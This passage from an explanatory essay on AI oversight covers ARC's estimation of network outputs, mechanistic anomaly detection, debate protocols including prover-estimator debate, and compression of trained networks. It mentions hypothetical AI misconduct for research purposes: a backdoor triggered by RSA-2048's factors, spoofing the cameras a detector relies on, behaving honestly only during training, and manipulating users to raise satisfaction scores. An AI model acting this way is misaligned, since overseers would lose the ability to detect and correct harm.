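An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the conjecture adds that finding the explanation takes at most a constant factor longer than training the network. ARC considers doubling the computation used for training a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The approach could help an overseer that is far less skilled than the system and doesn't understand the explanation, but only if someone supplies roughly as much computation as the developer used for training.

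### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

The Matching Sampling Principle relies on the broader idea that if a calculation gives a result that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a random reversible circuit shuffles its possible inputs much like a pack of cards. With 5 bits, there are 32 inputs and about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways to shuffle them, just one of which leaves every input where it was. Anyone who found a complicated circuit that did this would look for an explanation, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

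ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture formalises this idea as a statement about the limits of interpretability. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest testing the conjecture on random networks whose activation functions average zero. Such networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so a regular pattern across many outputs would be a striking coincidence unless something in the weights explained it.

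ARC's executive director describes the organisation's plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The director thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprise of this kind. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. The director thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

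The historical record supports the first bet better than the second. Those surprises were simple enough for people to notice on their own, but gradient descent, the automatic procedure that trains networks, finds far more complicated behaviour. ARC hopes a similar automatic search can find the explanations, but nobody yet knows how to set one up.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The network's width, *n*, is the number of neurons in each layer. Each input is a list of *n* random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from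 its weights, without running it.

The method describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means. The second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how far pairs of neurons vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. With κ for a cumulant, the covariance of two neurons' activities *Y* and *Z* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

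$$\kappa[Y, Z] = \mathbb{E}[YZ] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$$

The estimator starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. An exact formula gives the cumulants after multiplication by the weights. The non-linear function is harder to handle, so the estimator replaces it with a polynomial that fits it closely for inputs from a bell curve, and keeps only the most important terms. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the estimate of the average output.

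A small example shows what each order contributes. Suppose two ReLU neurons, A and B, each receive an input from a standard bell curve. Each outputs zero half the time, and its average output is about 0.40, with a variance of 0.34. A third neuron receives 2A − B and applies another ReLU. Its average input is 0.40 however A and B are related, but its average output depends on their covariance. If A and B are uncorrelated, the variance of 2A − B is 1.70, and approximating the input with a bell curve of that mean and variance gives an average output of 0.74. If A and B are always equal, the variance is 0.34 and the same approximation gives 0.48.

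The true answer in the second case is 0.40. When A and B are equal, 2A − B is A, which is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing. The bell curve gives an answer that is too high because part of it lies below zero. Higher cumulants correct errors of this kind.

Wide random networks need few such corrections. Each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the total is close to a bell curve, and the covariance between two neurons typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A neuron's own variance and other cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once do not shrink, so the method has to calculate them more carefully. When Wu and colleagues left out this more careful calculation, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

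### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

A single run takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications per layer, and reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs, so the computation needed for sampling grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. Wu and colleagues proved that the computation needed for the best version of their method grows only as *n*/ε<sup>2</sup> once ε is about 1/*n* or smaller. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. The result holds on average over random weights, so it may not hold for an individual network.

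The saving has to outweigh the work of tracking many cumulants. At width 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. The best version stores the highest order in a compressed form, which reduces this work by a factor of about *n* without changing the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion random runs per network to find the correct answers. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the program for real hardware.

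The error grows with depth because each layer adds to the errors of the one before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for cumulants up to order *K* and *L* hidden layers of width *n*, the squared error is proportional to (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>. If so, going from two layers to eight multiplies the squared error by 256 when *K* is 4, and the networks would have to be four times as wide to offset the increase.

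Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited outsiders to find better estimation methods for random networks, with or without sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to give cumulant-based methods a better chance, and set a deadline of 17 October 2026. The first phase does not refute the Matching Sampling Principle, which is only the claim that a good enough method exists, but nobody has yet shown that one exists for deep networks, even random ones.

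### Events too rare to sample

For an overseer, accuracy matters more on rare events than on averages. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the last ReLU in some of their networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared their method, using cumulants up to third order, with 5,695 random runs, which take a similar amount of computation.

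If the true probability is *p*, the typical error of *N* random runs, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Always guessing zero gives an error of 100%, so random runs do worse than guessing zero once *p* falls below 1/*N*. Suppose *p* is 100 times smaller than 1/*N*, or about one in 570,000. In 99 out of 100 attempts, the event never occurs in 5,695 runs and the estimate is zero. In the remaining attempt it occurs once, and the estimate is 100 times the true value. The typical error is 1,000% because it gives large misses extra weight.

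At such probabilities the cumulant method's error was less than 30%. It remained better than every alternative that Wu and colleagues tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/*N*.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock to show why an estimate of zero is hard to improve on. If one combination in a million opens the lock, estimating the chance that a random combination opens it as zero is off by only a millionth. But that estimate takes no work and contains no information about the lock. It also doesn't help an overseer tell whether the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion.

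The experiment favours the cumulant method in one respect. Values above 3 are rare because they lie far out in the tail of a nearly bell-shaped distribution, the kind the method describes best. A trained system might instead cause a catastrophe only when it meets a particular trigger, and success with smooth tails is weak evidence that the method would detect such a trigger.

ARC had earlier studied rare events in more complicated models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internal activity also beat plain sampling in those models, but importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice, so it works only if a search can find such inputs.

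### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method for random networks covers the beginning of training. The missing step is a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

Random networks are also the easy case because, as the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes, they contain no structure that an estimator needs to be told about. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an estimator that keeps only the low orders will miss them. ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" about which cumulants to track. Wu and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained a network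 of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using only mechanistic estimates of the smaller network's error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network's weights did not stay random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has fully explained only tiny trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* describes networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive coefficients. The inputs determine which of six pairs of coefficients applies. In four cases, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network would always be right if the coefficients were equal, but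 they differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate, in a handful of operations, an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so this does not work for larger networks. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by grouping similar cases. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Most of them track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. The other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro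 has almost four billion times as many parameters.

*Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. When ARC announced its contest in June 2026, it still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". For large models, *Returning to ARC* acknowledges that nobody can predict by analysing how GPT-5.6 works how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems, although anyone can measure that rate.

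Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues used inputs from a bell curve, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that only observation can show how often they want help with homework rather than advice about relationships. It considers sampling acceptable here because people's questions have not been adjusted to fool an overseer, whereas training may have adjusted the model's weights to look good. In a simple case, one could use samples to estimate the mean of a bell curve and then calculate the network's average output over that curve. ARC has spent little time on the general problem, and if an attacker tampers with the data, it is no longer safe to assume that the inputs were not chosen to fool the overseer.

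### Recording structure during training

For trained networks, ARC's *Competing with sampling* suggests compressing the weights as far as possible, into a form from which a program can quickly rebuild them, and then treating the compressed version as random. The reasoning is that if the weights contain structure that makes an estimator built for random weights inaccurate, that structure should also allow a shorter description of the weights. ARC has since said that this does not quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The relevant structure could then be in the scrambled result rather than in the weights themselves.

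Finding the structure in a finished network may be impossible if someone has obfuscated it. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe whenever its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Testers cannot produce those factors, but the model can check for them with a single multiplication. With good enough obfuscation, nobody could find that check in the weights either.

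ARC wants to avoid the problem by watching training. Whenever training adds structure to the weights, a second process would add a description of it to the estimator's advice, so the overseer would not have to extract it from the finished network. This could also reduce the capability gap. If the model learned a scientific fact that people do not know, the advice would contain it too, and the estimate could account for a plan that depends on it.

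Nobody has built such a process for a network of any interesting size, and ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The approach also requires a record of the network's training. Many people can download the weights of an open model such as V4-Pro, but only someone who was able to follow its training would have that record.

### When the detector itself is wrong

Even a perfect estimate of the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) shows only how often the detector will raise an alarm. A system more capable than the detector might cause harm that the detector does not recognise. For example, a system guarding a diamond could let someone steal it and feed a false picture to the cameras the detector relies on.

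ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy. An algorithm would first explain why the detector normally stays silent. In the example, the reason is that the diamond is in its place and the cameras are showing it. The algorithm would then flag any input for which the detector stays silent for a different reason, even if the picture looks the same. Developers could train the system to avoid these anomalies as well as the alarms.

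So far this is only a hope. The ARC researcher who describes the plan says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and that ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining ordinary behaviour. Until there is a conjecture with serious evidence behind it, training a system to lower the estimate could make matters worse, because the training might make the system better at evading the detector instead of less harmful.

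## The case that an overseer needs to check rather than predict

ARC's estimate of catastrophic risk is only as good as the detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to improve that judgement without relying on prediction. They can accept Vinge's principle because they deny that control requires predicting a system's exact moves. A judge may be able to tell whether an answer is right even if they could never have found it themselves.

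The judge may use the system itself, or others like it, to help check the work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that this can become circular, because people want AI most where human judgement is unreliable, yet they need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable. According to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the hope is to trace every answer that people rely on back to something a person fully understood.

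### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Nobody has factorised RSA-2048, but anyone could check the factors if a system produced them. Complexity theory distinguishes between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP is probably larger than P.

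*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P and NP to two levels of oversight. Tasks that people can demonstrate themselves correspond to P, and tasks that they can judge but not demonstrate, such as a backflip in a robot's body, correspond to NP. A single adviser that backs up its answers with proofs therefore lets a judge limited to P check answers to problems in NP.

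For many safety questions, an adviser can't always give the judge a short proof of its answer. It can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but it may have no short proof that a program has none. The judge then cannot tell whether the adviser searched carefully or is lying. A second adviser with a reason to find a hole would help.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose a game between two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, who may be AI systems or people:

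1. Alice and Bob receive a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, training should make the debaters honest, and the developers can then use the debaters' opening answers without holding a debate.

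Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly. The debate covers only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but each debater steers it towards the other's weakest point. If that point holds up, the judge has some reason to trust the rest.

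Suppose Alice says that a company's 1,000 invoices add up to $503,000, and Bob says that this is wrong. The judge has time to read only one invoice. In each round, Alice splits the disputed invoices in half and states a total for each half. The judge checks that the two totals add up to Alice's previous total, and Bob chooses which half to dispute next.

If the true total is $500,000, Alice has to hide the extra $3,000 somewhere. In every round, at least one of her two totals must be wrong, because two correct totals would add up to a correct sum. Each round cuts the disputed range by about half, so 1,000 invoices shrink to one in ten rounds, and a million would take only twenty. At the end, Alice may be claiming that a $400 invoice is for $3,400, and the judge only has to read that invoice. If Alice was right from the start, all her totals are correct and Bob loses whichever half he picks.

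The judge does very little work in this example, but Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must have added up the invoices himself. The invoice must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. They add that the method works perfectly when the parts of a case combine by something as simple as addition, but may not work when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

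### The complexity theorem

To state what debate can achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*. It reads the question *q* and the statements $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}$, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}) = 1$$

The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. With a single statement and no reply, this is the definition of NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with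 whom optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in this form.

PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. It includes the question of who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and questions about the state of a process after exponentially many steps. Computational irreducibility is therefore less of an obstacle to checking than to predicting. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a row of cells after a million steps of rule 110, for which nobody knows a general shortcut. Alice states the row at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the calculation is wrong. They repeat this within that half, and after twenty rounds the judge checks a single step, so only the debaters have to run the whole process.

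This works only for processes without randomness. If Alice claims that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, each toss is plausible on its own, but the chance of the whole series is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Irving and colleagues know of no natural debate protocol for such cases, which include most forecasts about the real world.

They also call the theorem an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computation who play perfectly. Real debaters must at least be about equally strong, or Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The judge must also be good enough. A judge may be able to check that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing all the technical terms, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues add that a judge who regards a system as highly competent may defer to it. *Collaborative Disagreement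 Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the two systems settle their disagreement together, which requires less of a weak judge but assumes that the systems are generally honest.

### Building a stronger judge from weaker ones

Another way to help a judge is to divide the work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person *H* trains a model *X* with the help of *X* itself. To answer a hard question, *H* breaks it into easier ones, gives these to copies of *X* and combines their answers. *H* and the copies form a team, denoted $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model then learns to give the team's answer directly, and *H* forms a new team with the improved model.

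At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what *H* can do alone. If *H* can add only two numbers at a time, the model first learns to add pairs. *H* can then add four numbers by asking the model for the sums of two pairs and adding the results, and the model learns to do that too. After ten stages the model can add 1,024 numbers, though *H* never added more than two at a time. Ideally, the final model behaves like an exponentially large team of copies of *H*.

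Errors can also accumulate. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, and if each has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%. The method also assumes that people can break up the tasks that matter. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic problems, such as finding distances in a network of points, but a program broke up the problems, so they draw no conclusion about whether people could break up real tasks. The finished model may also reach the team's answers in a completely different way, so a person who understood every step of the team's reasoning may not understand the model's.

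Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to judging. A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's judgments and then scores another system's work during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes training helpers on narrow tasks that people can judge unaided, then using those helpers to judge a more capable system. That system can then help judge the next one. To assess a research paper, for example, one helper might check the statistics and another might check the earlier literature.

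This works only if judging a result is easier than producing it, and the paper cites peer review as a case where it often is. Debate is less demanding for people than iterated amplification, because they don't have to think of the right sub-questions. An opponent who wants to win looks for the weak points instead.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could catch Alice in the invoice dispute because he could find which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

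Suppose Alice claims, in a debate with Bob, that RSA-2048 is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, so both debaters know she is wrong. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but nobody knows how to work out which. Bob has to guess, and Alice splits the range he picks into ten again. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide RSA-2048.

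A judge could settle this dispute by accepting the quick test. Disputes are harder to settle when an honest argument is long and depends on every step, because a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains an error they can't locate. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is not.

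Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people, and could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many steps, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost any conclusion.

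The complexity theorem avoids this problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factorise RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins. Nearly all of the theoretical gain from adding a second debater then disappears. In practice, debate could still help with arguments that are too long for a person to search but short enough for the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the answer that examining the whole argument would give.

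*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computation can win under different rules, but these rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when the system's own calculation is short.

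### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the prover, Alice, has to find an error. She still splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim until it reaches one the judge can decide directly. Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next or differ from the judge's final verdict, with more points for larger discrepancies.

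Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten more, his estimates for those are off by about one point. Alice earns very little because she cannot find an error in Bob's probabilities, and Bob never had to find the flaw in her argument.

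The same tactic can defeat an honest argument. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong without saying which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is almost right, while rejecting the conclusion completely.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the sub-claims and *f*(*z*) the conclusion that follows from them. Replace *z* with a random list *z*′ in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such *z*′,

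$$\Pr[f(z') \neq f(z)] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Now suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

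The guarantee also requires that Alice can find a stable way of splitting up the question and answer every sub-claim in it, and that the judge is right about the last sub-claim. It holds on average over many questions, so some individual answers may still be wrong. It covers only a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. When Alice knows only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even if they are true, which is safe but makes the method less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper.

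They prove that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided each claim has few sub-claims. The bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. But the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to get. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob without those answers.

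### How much stability is worth

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that removes some of these conditions. Alice also states which sub-claims are true, and she loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is less stable than the rules allow. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

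For example, if Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of finding one of them by checking a paper at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules can exclude arguments this fragile.

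If every claim has a stability of at most ρ and there are *d* rounds, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates will catch a false answer with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean examining 99<sup>3</sup>, or almost a million, claims. The guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

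Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions and knows nothing about how the judge decides, so stability is a real limit on this kind of debate. A safety claim that allows no exceptions is usually fragile. For example, the claim that none of 1,000 payments went to an unapproved account is false if even one did. If Alice splits the claim in half each round, ρ is 2 and there are ten rounds, so 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, and random debates save nothing over checking every payment.

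### Where checking is not enough

All these methods need steps that a judge can check, but much expert knowledge isn't a series of steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning and knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. An experienced doctor may recognise a rare illness from hundreds of earlier cases and be right 90% of the time, without being able to give a layperson an argument that justifies 90% confidence. Much of what a network learns could be of this kind. The judge of a debate would then have to either reject the network's correct answers or trust patterns that nobody has checked.

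Some harm also appears too late for the judge to see. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy, where it may take years to see a policy's real effects. Developers could reward a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable system might raise that score by manipulating the users. Debaters can argue about long-term effects in advance, but the judge then has to assess a forecast, with nothing like the single invoice to check.

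A system may also behave differently when nobody is checking. Debate gives a system that is trying to win a reason to be honest, but a system with another goal might argue honestly in training and act on that goal later. Even if a method makes 99.9% of answers correct, a capable system might save its wrong answers for the occasions that matter most. An overseer could keep holding debates about each action while the system is in use, but each verdict would have to arrive before the action takes effect.

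## How far trained networks can be compressed

Much of the evidence on whether trained networks have short descriptions comes from engineers, who compress networks because smaller models are cheaper to run. They use three main methods. Pruning deletes weights, quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Like all practical compressors, these methods give only upper bounds on the length of the shortest description.

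Quantizing a model with seven billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks it from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. At one megabyte per book, that is still 3,500 books of numbers, which would take 67 years to read at one book a week. The quantized network still has seven billion weights in the same places, so it is no easier to explain.

### Early results on image networks

The simplest way to prune a network is to set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, then train the rest a little longer to recover lost performance. The compressed file must also record which weights were kept. If half are kept, this record takes one bit per original weight, so a 16-bit network shrinks to an average of 9 bits per original weight: 8 for the kept values and 1 for the record. To reach 4 bits per weight, pruning alone would have to delete about 80% of the weights. Image networks often still work well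 after this much pruning, but well-trained language models usually do not. A likely reason is that there is always more text to learn, so spare weights get used during training.

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large untrained network already contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself, an idea they called the lottery ticket hypothesis. To find the smaller network, researchers train the large one, delete its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values before training and train again, usually for several rounds. If the hypothesis is right, a large network may be useful mainly because it gives training more chances to find a good solution, and the solution itself may be small. The search takes many times as much computation as ordinary training, which makes it impractical for the largest models. Critics also say that the networks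 that shrank most were often undertrained, or performed noticeably worse after shrinking.

Intrinsic dimension is a more direct measure of how many numbers training has to set. Researchers fix the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random table $P$, and let training change only a short list $z$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* with which the network still performs almost as well as it would after ordinary training. A random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so *z* is nearly the whole description. A network with a million weights and an intrinsic dimension of 1,000 therefore has a description about a thousand times shorter than its list of weights. But each number in *z* affects every weight a little, so its role is even harder to explain than that of a single weight.

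Citing work on distillation and intrinsic dimension, Lillicrap and Kording put the practical limit of compression for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at about 100,000 free parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 200 kilobytes, a fifth of a book. A person could read that much, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand even these compressed networks. For image recognition, the length of the description is therefore no longer the main obstacle to understanding.

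### Exact copies of language models

Language models are much larger, and exact compression saves only about a third of their size. The common BF16 format uses 16 bits per weight, with 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the order of magnitude), and 7 for the digits. Trained weights mostly use a few of the 256 possible exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most common account for over 95% of the weights in several leading models. An efficient code therefore needs, on average, fewer than 3 bits for the exponent and about 10.6 bits for the whole weight. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) uses this redundancy to compress models to about 70% of their original size without changing any output.

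This saving has little to do with what the models have learned. According to *LCT* (2026), the exponents of random numbers from a bell curve need 2.55 bits each, and those in the main weight tables of Nemotron-H-8B, a language model, need 2.58 to 2.70. The trained weights, considered one at a time, are about as hard to compress as random numbers. The calculation would miss a pattern that links many weights, such as one produced by a cipher.

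### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves more because it stores the weights only approximately. It typically divides the weights into groups of 128, finds the lowest and highest value in each group and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Four bits per weight allow 16 levels, so if the weights in a group range from −0.8 to 1.2, the levels are about 0.13 apart and no weight changes by more than 0.07. Better methods run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least, even if some weights change more.

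How far a model can be compressed depends on what the copy must preserve. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes three standards for the copy and tests the two looser ones on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The last column of the table below applies the paper's figures to a model with 7 billion parameters.

| What the copy preserves | Bits per parameter | Size |
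|---|---|---|
| Every output, exactly | about 11 | 9.6 GB |
| The probabilities of the next token, almost exactly | 5.0–6.6 | 4.4–5.8 GB |
| The average benchmark score, to within 1% | 3.3–4.7 | 2.9–4.1 GB |

The 3.3-bit figure somewhat overstates the compression because it leaves out layers that stayed at 16 bits. Two of the other models kept their scores when compressed to 3.59 bits.

For the middle standard, Helcig and colleagues measure how far the two models' probabilities for the next token overlap. If *p* is the original's probability for a token and *q* the copy's, the overlap is

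$$\sum_{k} \min(p_k, q_k)$$

Suppose the original gives "red" a probability of 70% and "blue" 30%, while the copy gives them 68% and 32%. The overlap is 68% + 30% = 98%, so the two models can pick the same word at most 98% of the time if they share their random choices. Helcig and colleagues require an overlap of about 99%. At that level, if the disagreements are independent, the chance that two 500-token answers match completely is below 1%. A small copy can therefore predict coarse behavior very well and still fail to predict long outputs exactly.

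At 2 bits the damage is greater and depends heavily on the method. A 2-bit Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy of 44% on seven reasoning tests with the older method GPTQ, and 51% with *D²Quant* (2026). Further progress is likely, but the savings so far are far below a hundredfold. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would still fill 800,000 books.

### Whether more training leaves less to remove

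If a network compresses well only because training has not yet used its full capacity, better-trained models should be harder to compress. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and found that the more text a model had been trained on, the more quantization afterwards degraded it. Beyond a certain point, extra training text made the quantized model worse. They suggest that longer training stores more information in the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

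*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion from over 1,500 quantized versions of the Pythia models, a research family whose developers published many intermediate stages of training. The increase in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed the formula

$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training text makes the damage about 44% worse, and going from 4 bits to 3 makes it almost five times as bad. The study extrapolates that a model with seven billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens would lose 0.4 at 4 bits, which means that it would typically give the correct next token a third less probability. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and the data stop at 206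 billion tokens.

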